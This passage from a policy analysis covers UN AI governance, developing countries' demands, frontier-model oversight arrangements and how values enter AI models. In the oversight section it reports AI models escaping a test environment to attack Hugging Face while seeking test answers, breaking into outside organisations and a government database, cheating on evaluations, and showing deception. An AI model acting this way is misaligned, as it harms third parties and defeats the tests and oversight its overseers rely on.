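Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, recommended 40 people for the panel from more than 2,600 candidates. The Assembly often approves such lists without a vote, as it did at the same meeting for two members of a UN inspection unit, one of them an American. But the United States demanded a vote on the panel, and its delegate called both the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence".

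Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. Paraguay and Tunisia both belong to the G77, whose spokeswoman had just expressed regret that a vote was being held. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with Russia and China, according to the Philippine newspaper Inquirer. Six months earlier, the United States had let resolution 79/325 pass without a vote, even though it forced a vote that same day on a routine text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics. Either its opposition to the panel had hardened since then, or it had not thought the earlier resolution worth losing a vote over.

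The panel's members include experts from Nigeria, Pakistan, Senegal, South Africa, Uganda, and Saint Kitts and Nevis, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The panel's experts completed a preliminary report in three months, in time for the Dialogue in July, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026).

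The panel found that the United States has roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, leaving some 10 per cent for all other countries. It also argued that a country with access to AI can still be disadvantaged because it has no influence over how others develop the technology. The G77 welcomed the report, saying it confirmed "through scientific evidence" what developing countries had long said.

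According to Tanner and colleagues, the panel also warned that the software work AI agents can do is doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling them lag behind. Policymakers who wait for clear evidence may therefore act too late. But the co-chairs refused to recommend any policies because they thought doing so would politicise the panel.

Some governments and researchers doubt that the panel is independent. Ukraine abstained because of Russia's nominee, who helped to manage a leading state-owned bank, according to the Ukrainian delegate. Britain asked the panel's members to publish their rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements, according to the UN's record of the vote. In July, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues argued in Tech Policy Press that the preliminary report "does not establish its independence". Dignum had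 served on the UN advisory body that first proposed the panel.

Members serve in a personal capacity, which offers some protection from outside pressure, and the panel makes no recommendations, so it has less to gain from pleasing anyone. But governments have been open about what they want from it. On the day the panel was appointed, China told it to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". This was an attempt to set the agenda of an independent body, though the request may be reasonable, since a panel of people from rich countries might well have neglected the subject.

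### What the coalition asks for

The Group of 77 considers AI "first and foremost, a development issue". In its July statement to the Dialogue, it asked for permanent capacity-building that strengthens universities, research centres and regulators, rather than isolated training courses, and for money to fund it. It also asked for the Dialogue to connect countries with partners who can help them, and for UN bodies to coordinate their work better.

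None of these would oblige a company to do anything. The G77 endorsed transparency, accountability and human oversight as principles, but it did not ask for inspections, licences or a treaty. Its July text was also softer than its January call for technology transfer "in particular from developed to developing countries". The July text still included technology transfer but did not specify the direction. By contrast, in the 1970s the group wanted a binding code for companies that sold technology abroad.

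The South Centre, a Geneva research body that belongs to developing-country governments, went further. Its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) called for mandatory knowledge sharing and technology transfer, and for a part in setting safety standards and evaluations. It also asked governments to treat the data used to train AI models as a "sovereign resource", so that developing countries could share in the benefits and control how others mine it. As with genetic data, such rights would be hard to enforce once the data is public. National sovereignty would also give the right to governments. The government of Senegal, for example, would decide who may train a model on Wolof songs and conversations, and the people who sang and spoke them might get no say and no money.

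BRICS, a group of eleven large emerging economies that includes Brazil, China, India and Russia, has also stressed sovereignty. In April 2025 its foreign ministers declared that AI should develop in line with national rules, according to CADE's *AI governance takes center stage as BRICS ministers sign new declaration*. *BRICS calls for inclusive global AI governance* (SAnews, 2025) reports that in September they called for AI governance under the UN, with meaningful participation by developing countries. National control is compatible with UN governance as long as the UN is a forum for discussion and leaves decisions to each country.

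India used a different forum, the AI Impact Summit, which it hosted in New Delhi in February 2026. The summit was the fourth in a series that began in Britain in 2023 and the first held in a developing country. By March, 92 countries had signed its declaration, according to a policy brief from the South Centre. The declaration covers seven themes, including wider access to computing and data, training for workers, and secure and trusted AI. It came with a charter on spreading AI resources, a shared collection of successful projects and a network of scientific institutes. Several companies that make frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, also promised to study how people use their products and to test them better across languages and cultures.

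All of this is voluntary. The United States signed the New Delhi declaration the same month it voted against the UN panel, probably because the declaration created no UN body and imposed no obligations on it. India therefore obtained a US signature that the G77 could not get, but on a text that requires less of its signatories.

### The Geneva meeting

El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. In their summary, they reported more than 3,000 attendees, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. A law blog repeats another UN count of more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states. Despite its vote in February, the United States sent an adviser from the White House science office, who talked about adoption and economic growth.

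Six months of consultations had produced more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, and most other groups ranked safety first. A ministry in a country with no frontier AI developer can hope to benefit from capacity-building but has no such company to regulate. Researchers and campaigners had less to gain from capacity-building funds and more reason to think about risks. The ranking reflects the priorities of people who write to the UN and does not measure public opinion. The two aims also overlap, because a country needs trained staff and computing power before it can test a model for safety.

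The co-chairs published their 18-page summary on 8 September. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four points on which they saw views converging. AI holds promise if countries weigh its risks and build capacity. Gaps in infrastructure, data and skills shape who benefits, and closing them requires investment. Human rights, particularly the protection of children, matter throughout an AI system's life. No government, company or institution can govern AI alone. Hardly anyone would object to these points, so they offer little help in making decisions.

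Governments agreed less on human rights than the summary suggests. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) points out that the G77's July statement did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Uruguay, which read it out, referred to human rights law in its own national statement, so the omission probably reflects what 134 governments could agree on and does not prove that the group rejects human rights. Japan's statement also left out human rights, and in September the G77's foreign ministers reaffirmed the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. But the July statement asked for "full respect for national sovereignty" and for "tolerance and respect in the digital space". A government could cite the second phrase to protect a minority from abuse, or to object to a chatbot that mocked its president.

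The Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that includes Ghana and Kenya, wanted international human rights law to be central to AI governance. Its statement warned of unlawful surveillance, censorship and discrimination, according to CADE's *Freedom Online Coalition calls for rights-based AI governance at UN dialogue*.

Civil society organisations from developing countries made complaints that their own governments did not. In their *Joint statement* (2026), two coalitions of these organisations, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, blamed "a handful of US and Chinese transnational corporations" for dominating AI. The G77, which speaks jointly with China, had said only that AI capabilities were "highly concentrated" and named no country.

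The coalitions made five demands. They wanted an end to "extractivism", their word for taking labour, minerals, land, water and energy from poor communities that get little in return. They asked for remedies when companies do harm, fairer rules on data, and public investment in computing power that everyone could use. They also wanted to apply the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, which comes from environmental law. Under this principle every country shares a duty, but those that did most to cause a problem, or are most able to solve it, must do more. The principle is harder to apply to AI than to climate change, because a country's past emissions can be measured but there is no agreed way to measure its share of the harm from AI.

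### Money for capacity-building

The advisory body that proposed the panel also proposed a Global Fund for AI. Guterres took up the idea in a July 2025 report on voluntary financing, which suggested that the fund could help every country secure a "minimum irreducible AI capacity" in skills, computing, data and models. The G77 welcomed the report in January 2026, and in February Guterres called for $3 billion for the fund in New Delhi. In July the G77 asked governments to put the financing options into operation. The South Centre still called it "the proposed Global Fund" that month, and in September DR Congo's prime minister backed what was still a proposed capacity-building fund at the General Assembly.

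Three billion dollars would not buy much hardware for the G77's 134 members. Split equally, it comes to about $22 million each. The South Centre cites industry estimates that a data centre in Asia and the Pacific costs at least $5 million to $6 million per megawatt to build, so each country could afford roughly four megawatts. In the United States, companies are building single AI sites of more than a thousand megawatts. Building in Africa can cost 10 to 20 per cent more than the world average, hot climates raise maintenance costs, and electricity is a further expense.

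A sensible fund would not divide its money this way, because a few regional centres, or training for regulators and engineers, would achieve more. But even if donors provided the full $3 billion, it would free few countries from dependence on foreign companies' computers.

Donors may not contribute to AI financing for developing countries, because contributions would be voluntary. Donors to the Multilateral Fund for the ozone layer, by contrast, pay agreed shares based on the UN's scale. The G77 now asks only for "voluntary" financing, presumably because it sees no chance of anything stronger. The funds for internet access and genetic data also relied on voluntary contributions and raised very little. Technology companies are another possible source of money. In July the ITU brought together the leaders of countries such as Rwanda, Nigeria and Togo with executives from Nvidia, Amazon and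 Microsoft in a new commission on access to AI. It is not yet clear whether the companies will contribute money.

### Disagreements in New York

Interest in AI had grown sharply by September. Bangladesh's foreign minister said that 128 delegations had raised the subject at the UN that year, whereas only five had done so four years earlier, according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects the speeches, which show that the governments agreed on little beyond a wish to be included.

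Barbados made the most direct claim to a say in the rules for AI. Its prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that a technology affecting every state "must be governed by rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". DR Congo's foreign minister took the same position at a Security Council meeting on AI, objecting to receiving standards that developing countries had not helped to write. DR Congo's prime minister and South Africa's foreign minister both connected AI with their countries' minerals.

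Nigeria was worried about too much caution. Its vice-president, Kashim Shettima, delivering President Bola Tinubu's speech, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." He accepted that AI could be used in war but also expected it to improve health care, farming and schools. Pakistan took calls to slow the development of frontier AI seriously, but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping".

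President Javier Milei of Argentina opposed any early regulation and offered limited liability and tax incentives to companies that work with AI agents. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, spoke of each nation's right to develop "its own models". That aim is realistic for India, which has the engineers and the market, but much less so for Barbados. A small country gains more from common rules because it has little chance of imposing its own.

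Some of these differences come from what each government hopes to attract. Argentina wants investment, and strict international rules would take away its advantage over more cautious countries. Nigeria may fear that rich countries, having built their own systems, will tell others to wait. Members of the coalition have also begun to join rival groups. Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama joined Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on supply chains for chips and AI, less than two weeks before El Salvador co-chaired the Dialogue in Geneva. In July, 29 countries signed up to an AI organisation that China is setting up in Shanghai.

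### An opening or a talking shop?

Participants in a July discussion of the Geneva meeting disagreed about what the meeting had achieved. Tanner and colleagues, whose rules barred them from naming speakers, report that more than one called it the first genuine opportunity for governments of the Global South to shape the direction of AI governance. Others found the debate abstract and its direction unclear.

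The case for optimism is mainly that these countries had fared much worse elsewhere. In 2024 the UN's advisory body found that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, took part in none of seven prominent international AI initiatives outside the UN. In Geneva they could speak on equal terms, question the scientists and help choose the subjects. The panel's report also gives small foreign ministries a free account of the evidence, which they could not have produced themselves.

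But the Dialogue cannot oblige the United States or China to do anything, as Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) observes. It has no budget for capacity-building and no authority over companies. Its broad membership is also a handicap, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), because a text that every country can accept tends to contain only what the least willing countries will agree to. The Internet Governance Forum has worked under similar limits for twenty years.

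Chatham House sees more promise in technical work. Costa Rica proposed in Geneva that countries agree by 2027 on shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documents, compatible incident reports and tests in several languages. If Brazil and the European Union accepted the same test results, for example, a Kenyan company with an AI system that helps nurses read X-rays could sell it in both places without paying for two sets of tests. Such an agreement would not require the United States and China to resolve their disagreements, and it would help small developers most, since large ones can afford duplicate tests.

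The sceptics have the stronger case if the purpose is to restrain powerful companies. But the G77 did not ask for that, and several of its members plainly do not want it. Meeting the group's actual requests would take money and partnerships, and so far there is little sign of either. The Dialogue has given developing countries a real chance to influence the agenda, which is worth having, but their campaigns have seldom lacked a place on the agenda.

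Developing countries may also run out of time. According to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the next session is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, co-chaired by South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis. The South Centre wants a third session in a developing country, where fewer delegates would struggle with visas and travel costs, and the Group of 77 has asked for help with travel. But participants in the July discussion noted that the Dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more. A new secretary-general takes office in January and cannot abolish the Dialogue, because the Assembly created it, but Chatham House warns that it could become a lower priority. The panel's members serve until February 2029, but unless the Assembly renews the Dialogue, it will not meet to discuss their 2028 report.

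## Who oversees the most advanced AI models

Neither the UN's Dialogue nor its scientific panel can inspect an AI company. The people who can examine a frontier model before its release are the developer's staff, a few evaluators and officials the developer has agreed to admit, and regulators in the handful of places with laws on the subject. Nearly all of them work in the United States, Europe or China.

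Other countries are still exposed to the risks. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke out of their test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey's *Access is Not Safety*, the models were looking for the answers to their test. Anthropic then checked its own tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into outside organisations. In September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests, and a ministry in Ghana or Peru would have had none either.

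### Inspection by invitation

A developer's own staff see more of its models than anyone else does. They can stop a training run or refuse to release a model, but they work for the company that profits from it. Participants in the July discussion reported by Tanner and colleagues noted that outsiders can learn little about these decisions beyond what the companies choose to publish.

Some developers now give outside evaluators access under contract. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to its employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can remove confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication.

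Evaluators do publish unwelcome findings. In June METR reported that one OpenAI model had cheated so much on tests that METR could not reliably measure its abilities. But the company chooses the evaluator and agrees the scope of the work with it. None of these four organisations is from a developing country.

The US government also relies on companies' consent. An executive order of 2 June 2026 invites developers to give federal agencies up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before release, and it rules out any compulsory licence. Tanner and colleagues note that the order does not instruct officials to test the models for safety during that period. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency, has separate agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI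 and xAI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*) signed a White House accord containing further voluntary commitments. The White House said in December that the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

Several other governments have set up AI safety institutes, which test models and study their risks. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in July and said it had never seen a model show autonomy and deception so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. In May 2024 ten countries and the European Union agreed that their institutes would work together in a network. According to the UK government, the network would share information about models' capabilities and risks and about harmful incidents. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) lists only one participant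 from the G77, Singapore. Kenya became a founding member when the network launched that November, and India has since created an institute. Membership helps Kenyan officials learn how to test models, but it does not entitle them to see unreleased models.

A few regulators have compulsory powers. The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and impose fines. China requires a security assessment before a company offers a chatbot to the public, and California requires frontier developers to report serious incidents. China is the only developing country in this group and the only developing country with several frontier developers on its territory.

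### When foreigners lost access

On 2 June 2026 Anthropic gave European organisations, including NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Claude Mythos 5. The model is exceptionally good at finding flaws in software, which helps attackers exploit them and defenders repair them. Ten days later the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey write that the stated reason "proved overstated", and the United States lifted the order on 1 July.

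In the same month that the US government declined to make safety checks compulsory, it ordered a company to exclude foreigners. The order shows that access to an American model can end at short notice, and that users cannot examine the reasons or appeal the decision. It does not prove that Washington wants to keep AI from the rest of the world, because it lasted only 19 days and concerned a model with obvious military uses. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey are worried about Sweden, even though it belongs to NATO and the EU. Ghana and Peru would have much less influence over such a decision.

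The US government also delayed the release of another Anthropic model, Fable 5. Afterwards, according to Tanner and colleagues, many members of Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain partnership, wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to frontier models. Several firms have turned to Chinese models where American ones are harder to get or too expensive, and others use both.

Many Chinese models are open-weight, so a Kenyan company that has downloaded one can keep running it whatever the US or Chinese government decides. Some participants in the July discussion thought these releases had done more for capacity-building than China's diplomatic promises. But they also saw Chinese developers becoming less open under commercial pressure, and a company that depends on free downloads has no right to the next version.

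Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey propose that mid-sized economies pool their computers, electricity, data and researchers to train frontier models together. Members would have guaranteed access to the models and a say in how they are trained and tested. The plan is ambitious even for Europe, which has about a tenth of the American computing capacity for AI. It also depends on techniques for spreading one training run across several countries, which nobody has yet shown to work at the scale of the largest models. A developing country would need something to contribute in order to join.

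### Five arrangements compared

Between June and November 2026 governments promoted several arrangements that might give more countries a role. Their memberships overlap, but their powers are slight.

| Arrangement | Members | What it can do | Place for developing countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 26 countries by 25 September | Urges compulsory testing and asks the UN's members to explore a new institution | Five G77 members among the first backers |
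| Paris declaration | Nine states and nine companies | Records promises on testing, incident reports and shutdown mechanisms | Bahrain and Sierra Leone signed |
| US–China talks | Two states | Provide a channel for AI incidents | None apart from China |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 founding members by November | Promotes cooperation and capacity-building | Most of its members |
| Pax Silica | 24 signatories by the end of June | Coordinates supply chains for chips, AI and minerals | Several members, mostly in Latin America among those that joined in June |

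### The Call for Control

Norway and Finland launched their appeal on 21 September 2026. The President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) carries the names of 22 leaders and ministers from Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, and from the European Commission. Four days later the number of countries had risen to 26, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026).

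The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to agree on common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when a model's abilities cross a threshold.

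Bahrain, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates belong to the G77, and the text makes some allowance for their concerns. It calls for trusted evaluation and scientific expertise in all regions, and for safety measures that do not widen the gap in access to AI. An institution under the UN might also give small countries a vote, which a contract between a company and an evaluator would not. But the Call does not specify who would make testing compulsory, and its backers have few frontier companies to regulate. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed it.

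Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, went further the next day and asked for a UN convention on AI. Britain's prime minister wants his country's G20 presidency in 2027 to produce a single set of global standards. The G20 has the advantage of including the United States and China along with Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa, but nearly all the smaller developing countries would be left out.

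### The Security Council meeting

On 23 September, France, which held the Security Council's presidency that month, brought frontier AI before the Council. It was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. Not counting China, seven of the Council's fifteen members in 2026 belong to the G77: Bahrain, Colombia, DR Congo, Liberia, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia. Unlike the General Assembly, the Council can impose obligations on every state, but the United States and China can each veto a resolution.

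Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, called for the licensing of frontier AI, according to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026). He also wanted countries to agree on what counts as an AI incident and to report incidents through a shared system. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises proposals from two chief executives. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted systems that would let states assess frontier models for themselves.

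The companies were therefore asking for more international cooperation than their own government would accept. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He also said that rapid progress was no reason to pause, according to Xinhua. He had taken the same position a year earlier, when he told the Council that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

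China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for solidarity and equal attention to development and security. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) describes China as favouring shared global governance. This is closer to what the G77 asks for, but China has so far taken on few corresponding obligations. It has signed neither the Call for Control nor the Paris declaration, both of which favour independent testing. Russia wanted each state to decide for itself how to keep AI under human control.

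At the same meeting, DR Congo complained about being excluded from writing standards, and Pakistan warned of "gatekeeping". Jahangir and Hendrix explain that Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, feared that a few countries or companies would use a slowdown to control who got the technology. The two worries are different, because African governments could help write a rule that still had this effect, for instance if it required a licence that only companies with large legal departments could afford.

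Dar's fear is reasonable after the order on Mythos 5, though a slowdown would not necessarily hurt latecomers. If only the leading developers had to pause their largest training runs, others would have time to catch up. But if governments also restricted chip sales or access to existing models, the gap would grow. Developing countries had voiced a similar fear of being left behind at the Council's AI debate in September 2025, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*.

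António Guterres returned to the subject at the Council on 24 November. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he called for common baselines for frontier models, common methods of verifying risks, and a multilateral framework with "credible and independent oversight". He has no power to create such a framework, and the American position makes the Council unlikely to do so soon.

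### The Paris declaration

French President Emmanuel Macron gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November, many of them by video. They worked on a declaration that the Élysée published as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway as the signatory states. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone.

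The Dutch text also lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Google and Meta did not sign. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, took part in the meeting, but neither the United States nor China signed.

Governments and companies promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. Developers agreed to disclose known risks and to have ways to shut down models under their control, even during training. Governments will offer confidential channels for employees to report dangers. The signatories also want rapid alerts about serious incidents.

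These commitments are more specific than anything in the Geneva summary, and some of the companies that would have to carry them out have signed. But developers have to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements, which largely leaves the present contracts in place. National authorities set or recognise the safety standards, and the text contains no shared limits on risk. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the text lacks teeth.

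Sierra Leone could still benefit from the public repository of test methods and results that the signatories plan, because its officials could consult evaluations they could not afford to run. But it could not stop the release of a model that failed a test. Kenya and South Africa, which had backed the Call for Control, are not among the signatories. The declaration also does not take up the Call's idea of an international institution. Its signatories would only explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with reporting incidents.

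### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States objects to global governance but has still held talks with China. After a summit in September 2026, it announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents. The Center on International Cooperation calls this a narrow deal. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China's account referred to keeping AI under human control. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but this did not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

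A channel of this kind could benefit everyone. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, a quick explanation might persuade Beijing that it was an accident. The two governments can also agree on such arrangements much faster than 193 governments can. But other countries are not part of the talks, and the announcements do not promise them any information. If the same agent damaged a bank in Nigeria, the Nigerian government might not be told.

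### WAICO and Pax Silica

Developing countries can, however, join the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China is setting up in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July, including Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) also lists Belarus, Brazil, Cuba, Serbia and Venezuela as signatories. WAICO had 38 founding members by November, when Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reported that China had become the first country to ratify the agreement.

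China presents WAICO as a way for poorer countries to develop their own AI, unlike Western arrangements that leave them out. Its stated aims are to promote cooperation and to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. They do not include inspecting AI models, whether Chinese or foreign.

Participants in the July discussion dismissed the organisation as an exercise in appearances, with no clear commitments, no Western members and few African ones. The claim about African members is hard to reconcile with The Next Web's figures, which include ten African countries among the 29 signatories. The lack of commitments is a more serious criticism, but only one member has ratified the organisation, so it has had little chance to deliver anything.

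In December 2025, the United States launched Pax Silica, which also covers rare earths, with a non-binding declaration. Ten partners joined at a meeting in Washington in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. The new partners included the EU, Germany, Greece, the Netherlands, Kazakhstan and the five Latin American countries mentioned earlier.

The practical offer is modest so far. The US State Department plans three funding agreements of $1 million to $50 million each, or at most $150 million in total. The money is for a digital system to certify the origin of chips, AI equipment and minerals and speed them through customs, starting with a trial in Panama. The plan does not give Panama a say over frontier models or guarantee that it can use them. Several participants in the July discussion wondered what Pax Silica had to offer, since it had no public plan.

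Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June, signed the WAICO agreement in July and backed the Call for Control in September. It sells minerals to the world and has long borders with China and Russia, so it has good reasons to stay on good terms with everyone. None of the three commitments appears to exclude the others, but keeping all of them will be harder if Washington or Beijing makes access to chips or models conditional on loyalty. The participants in July feared that the two groups together would push other governments to take sides.

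### The nuclear bargain

The Call's proposed institution has a partial precedent in nuclear energy. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, they received recognition of their right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of help in obtaining it. The nuclear powers also promised to negotiate on disarmament.

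India refused to join the treaty, and in 1974 it exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Seven supplier countries responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agreed on stricter conditions for exports. In 1992 the group decided to sell reactors and fuel only to countries that opened all their nuclear facilities to inspection. Many developing countries complained that the suppliers were restricting access that the treaty had promised them. Pakistan, which belongs to neither the treaty nor the group, described much the same danger when it spoke of gatekeeping in AI.

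The comparison holds in that a few suppliers control a technology with peaceful and dangerous uses, and can change the conditions of access after others depend on it. A developing country that accepted safety rules in exchange for access to AI models would want the access written down as precisely as the rules.

The comparison with nuclear inspection fails over whom to inspect. Nuclear inspectors mainly check countries that have no nuclear weapons, while the nuclear powers voluntarily open only some civilian sites. The frontier AI developers that most need inspecting are in the United States and China, which would have to accept scrutiny that the nuclear powers largely avoided. AI inspectors would also have trouble knowing what to measure. They could count the chips in a data centre, much as nuclear inspectors weigh plutonium, but there is no agreed measure of how dangerous a model is. Anyone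 can also copy an open-weight model without leaving a trace.

The countries without nuclear weapons also had something to bargain with, because many of them could have tried to build a bomb and agreed not to. Few developing countries could build a frontier model, so a promise not to build one would be worth very little to the United States or China.

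## Whose values AI models express

Many people in developing countries already use frontier models from abroad. They ask about homework and illness, and also whether to marry against their parents' wishes or report a dishonest boss. Any useful answer to questions like the last two favours some values over others. Company staff in the United States and China make most of the choices that shape these answers, although the businesses and governments that adapt the models make some too.

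### How values get into a model

A developer first trains a model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of web pages, books and other text, and the model picks up attitudes that are common in that text. English made up about 93 per cent of the words used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Developers now rarely publish such figures. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* suggests that some languages have far more training data than others, but does not give each language's share. Engineers decide which sources to include and how much weight to give them, but they can only choose from what people have written down, so a language with few websites has little influence whatever the engineers intend.

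The developer then pays people to compare the model's answers, and trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. When OpenAI described this method in 2022, it employed about 40 contractors, most of them English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia. Some therefore lived in developing countries, but they followed OpenAI's instructions, so their location is weak evidence of whose values they applied. AI models can also do part of the rating. Under Anthropic's "constitutional AI" method, the model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. This gives more power to whoever writes the principles.

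Those principles now fill long documents. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the character and values that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. Both lead authors work for Anthropic, and the other named authors include "several Claude models". The constitution runs to about 20,000 words, and Anthropic uses it both when training Claude on example answers and when rewarding good ones, according to *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026). OpenAI first published its equivalent, the Model Spec, in 2024 and revises it in response to experience and public comments. Outsiders can advise on either document, but the companies, both based in San Francisco, decide what it contains. Chinese developers have less freedom, because rules in force since August 2023 require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values".

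The deployer, the business or ministry that offers the model to users, makes the last choices. A bank in Nairobi can instruct its chatbot to be formal and discuss only banking. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) reports that governments consistently ask for "sovereign AI" that they can build with the company, and that Estonia is testing a version of ChatGPT for students that follows the local curriculum. OpenAI allows localisation to affect language and tone but not the substance or balance of the facts. If a country's law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, the answer must show the user what kind of information is missing and why. A deployer that downloads an open-weight model can retrain it and ignore such rules.

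### What a values survey can measure

Most researchers measure a model's values by giving it a questionnaire written for people. They often use the World Values Survey, in which people in dozens of countries answer the same questions. For example, respondents rate how justifiable homosexuality is, from 1 ("never") to 10 ("always").

Suppose that in one country 50 per cent of people answer 1 to a question, 30 per cent answer 3 and 20 per cent answer 8, while a model answers 9. The model's answer is on average 6 points from theirs, or 0.67 on a scale where 1 is the greatest possible distance. If the model answers 7 when the researcher mentions the country, the average distance falls to 4.4 points, or 0.49, a reduction of 0.18 on that scale. An answer of 3 would still be 2 points away on average, and no answer would be closer, because the people disagree.

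Because few users ask a chatbot for a number from 1 to 10, Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, also turned each survey question into a request for advice. For this question, a father writes that his 19-year-old son has just come out as gay. The father's parents want him to say that this is wrong, his wife wants to support the son, and he does not know what to do. A separate run of the same model then estimates where the model's advice falls on the survey's scale.

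Pourdavood put 55 survey questions to Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, and correlated its answers with national averages from 90 countries. A correlation of 1 would mean that the model and a country had the same pattern of answers. Claude was closest to Germany (0.86), the Netherlands (0.85) and New Zealand (0.84), and furthest from Libya (0.28), Pakistan (0.29) and Myanmar (0.34). The United States ranked only fourteenth, at 0.77, so "American values" does not quite describe the leaning. A smaller Claude model had the same profile.

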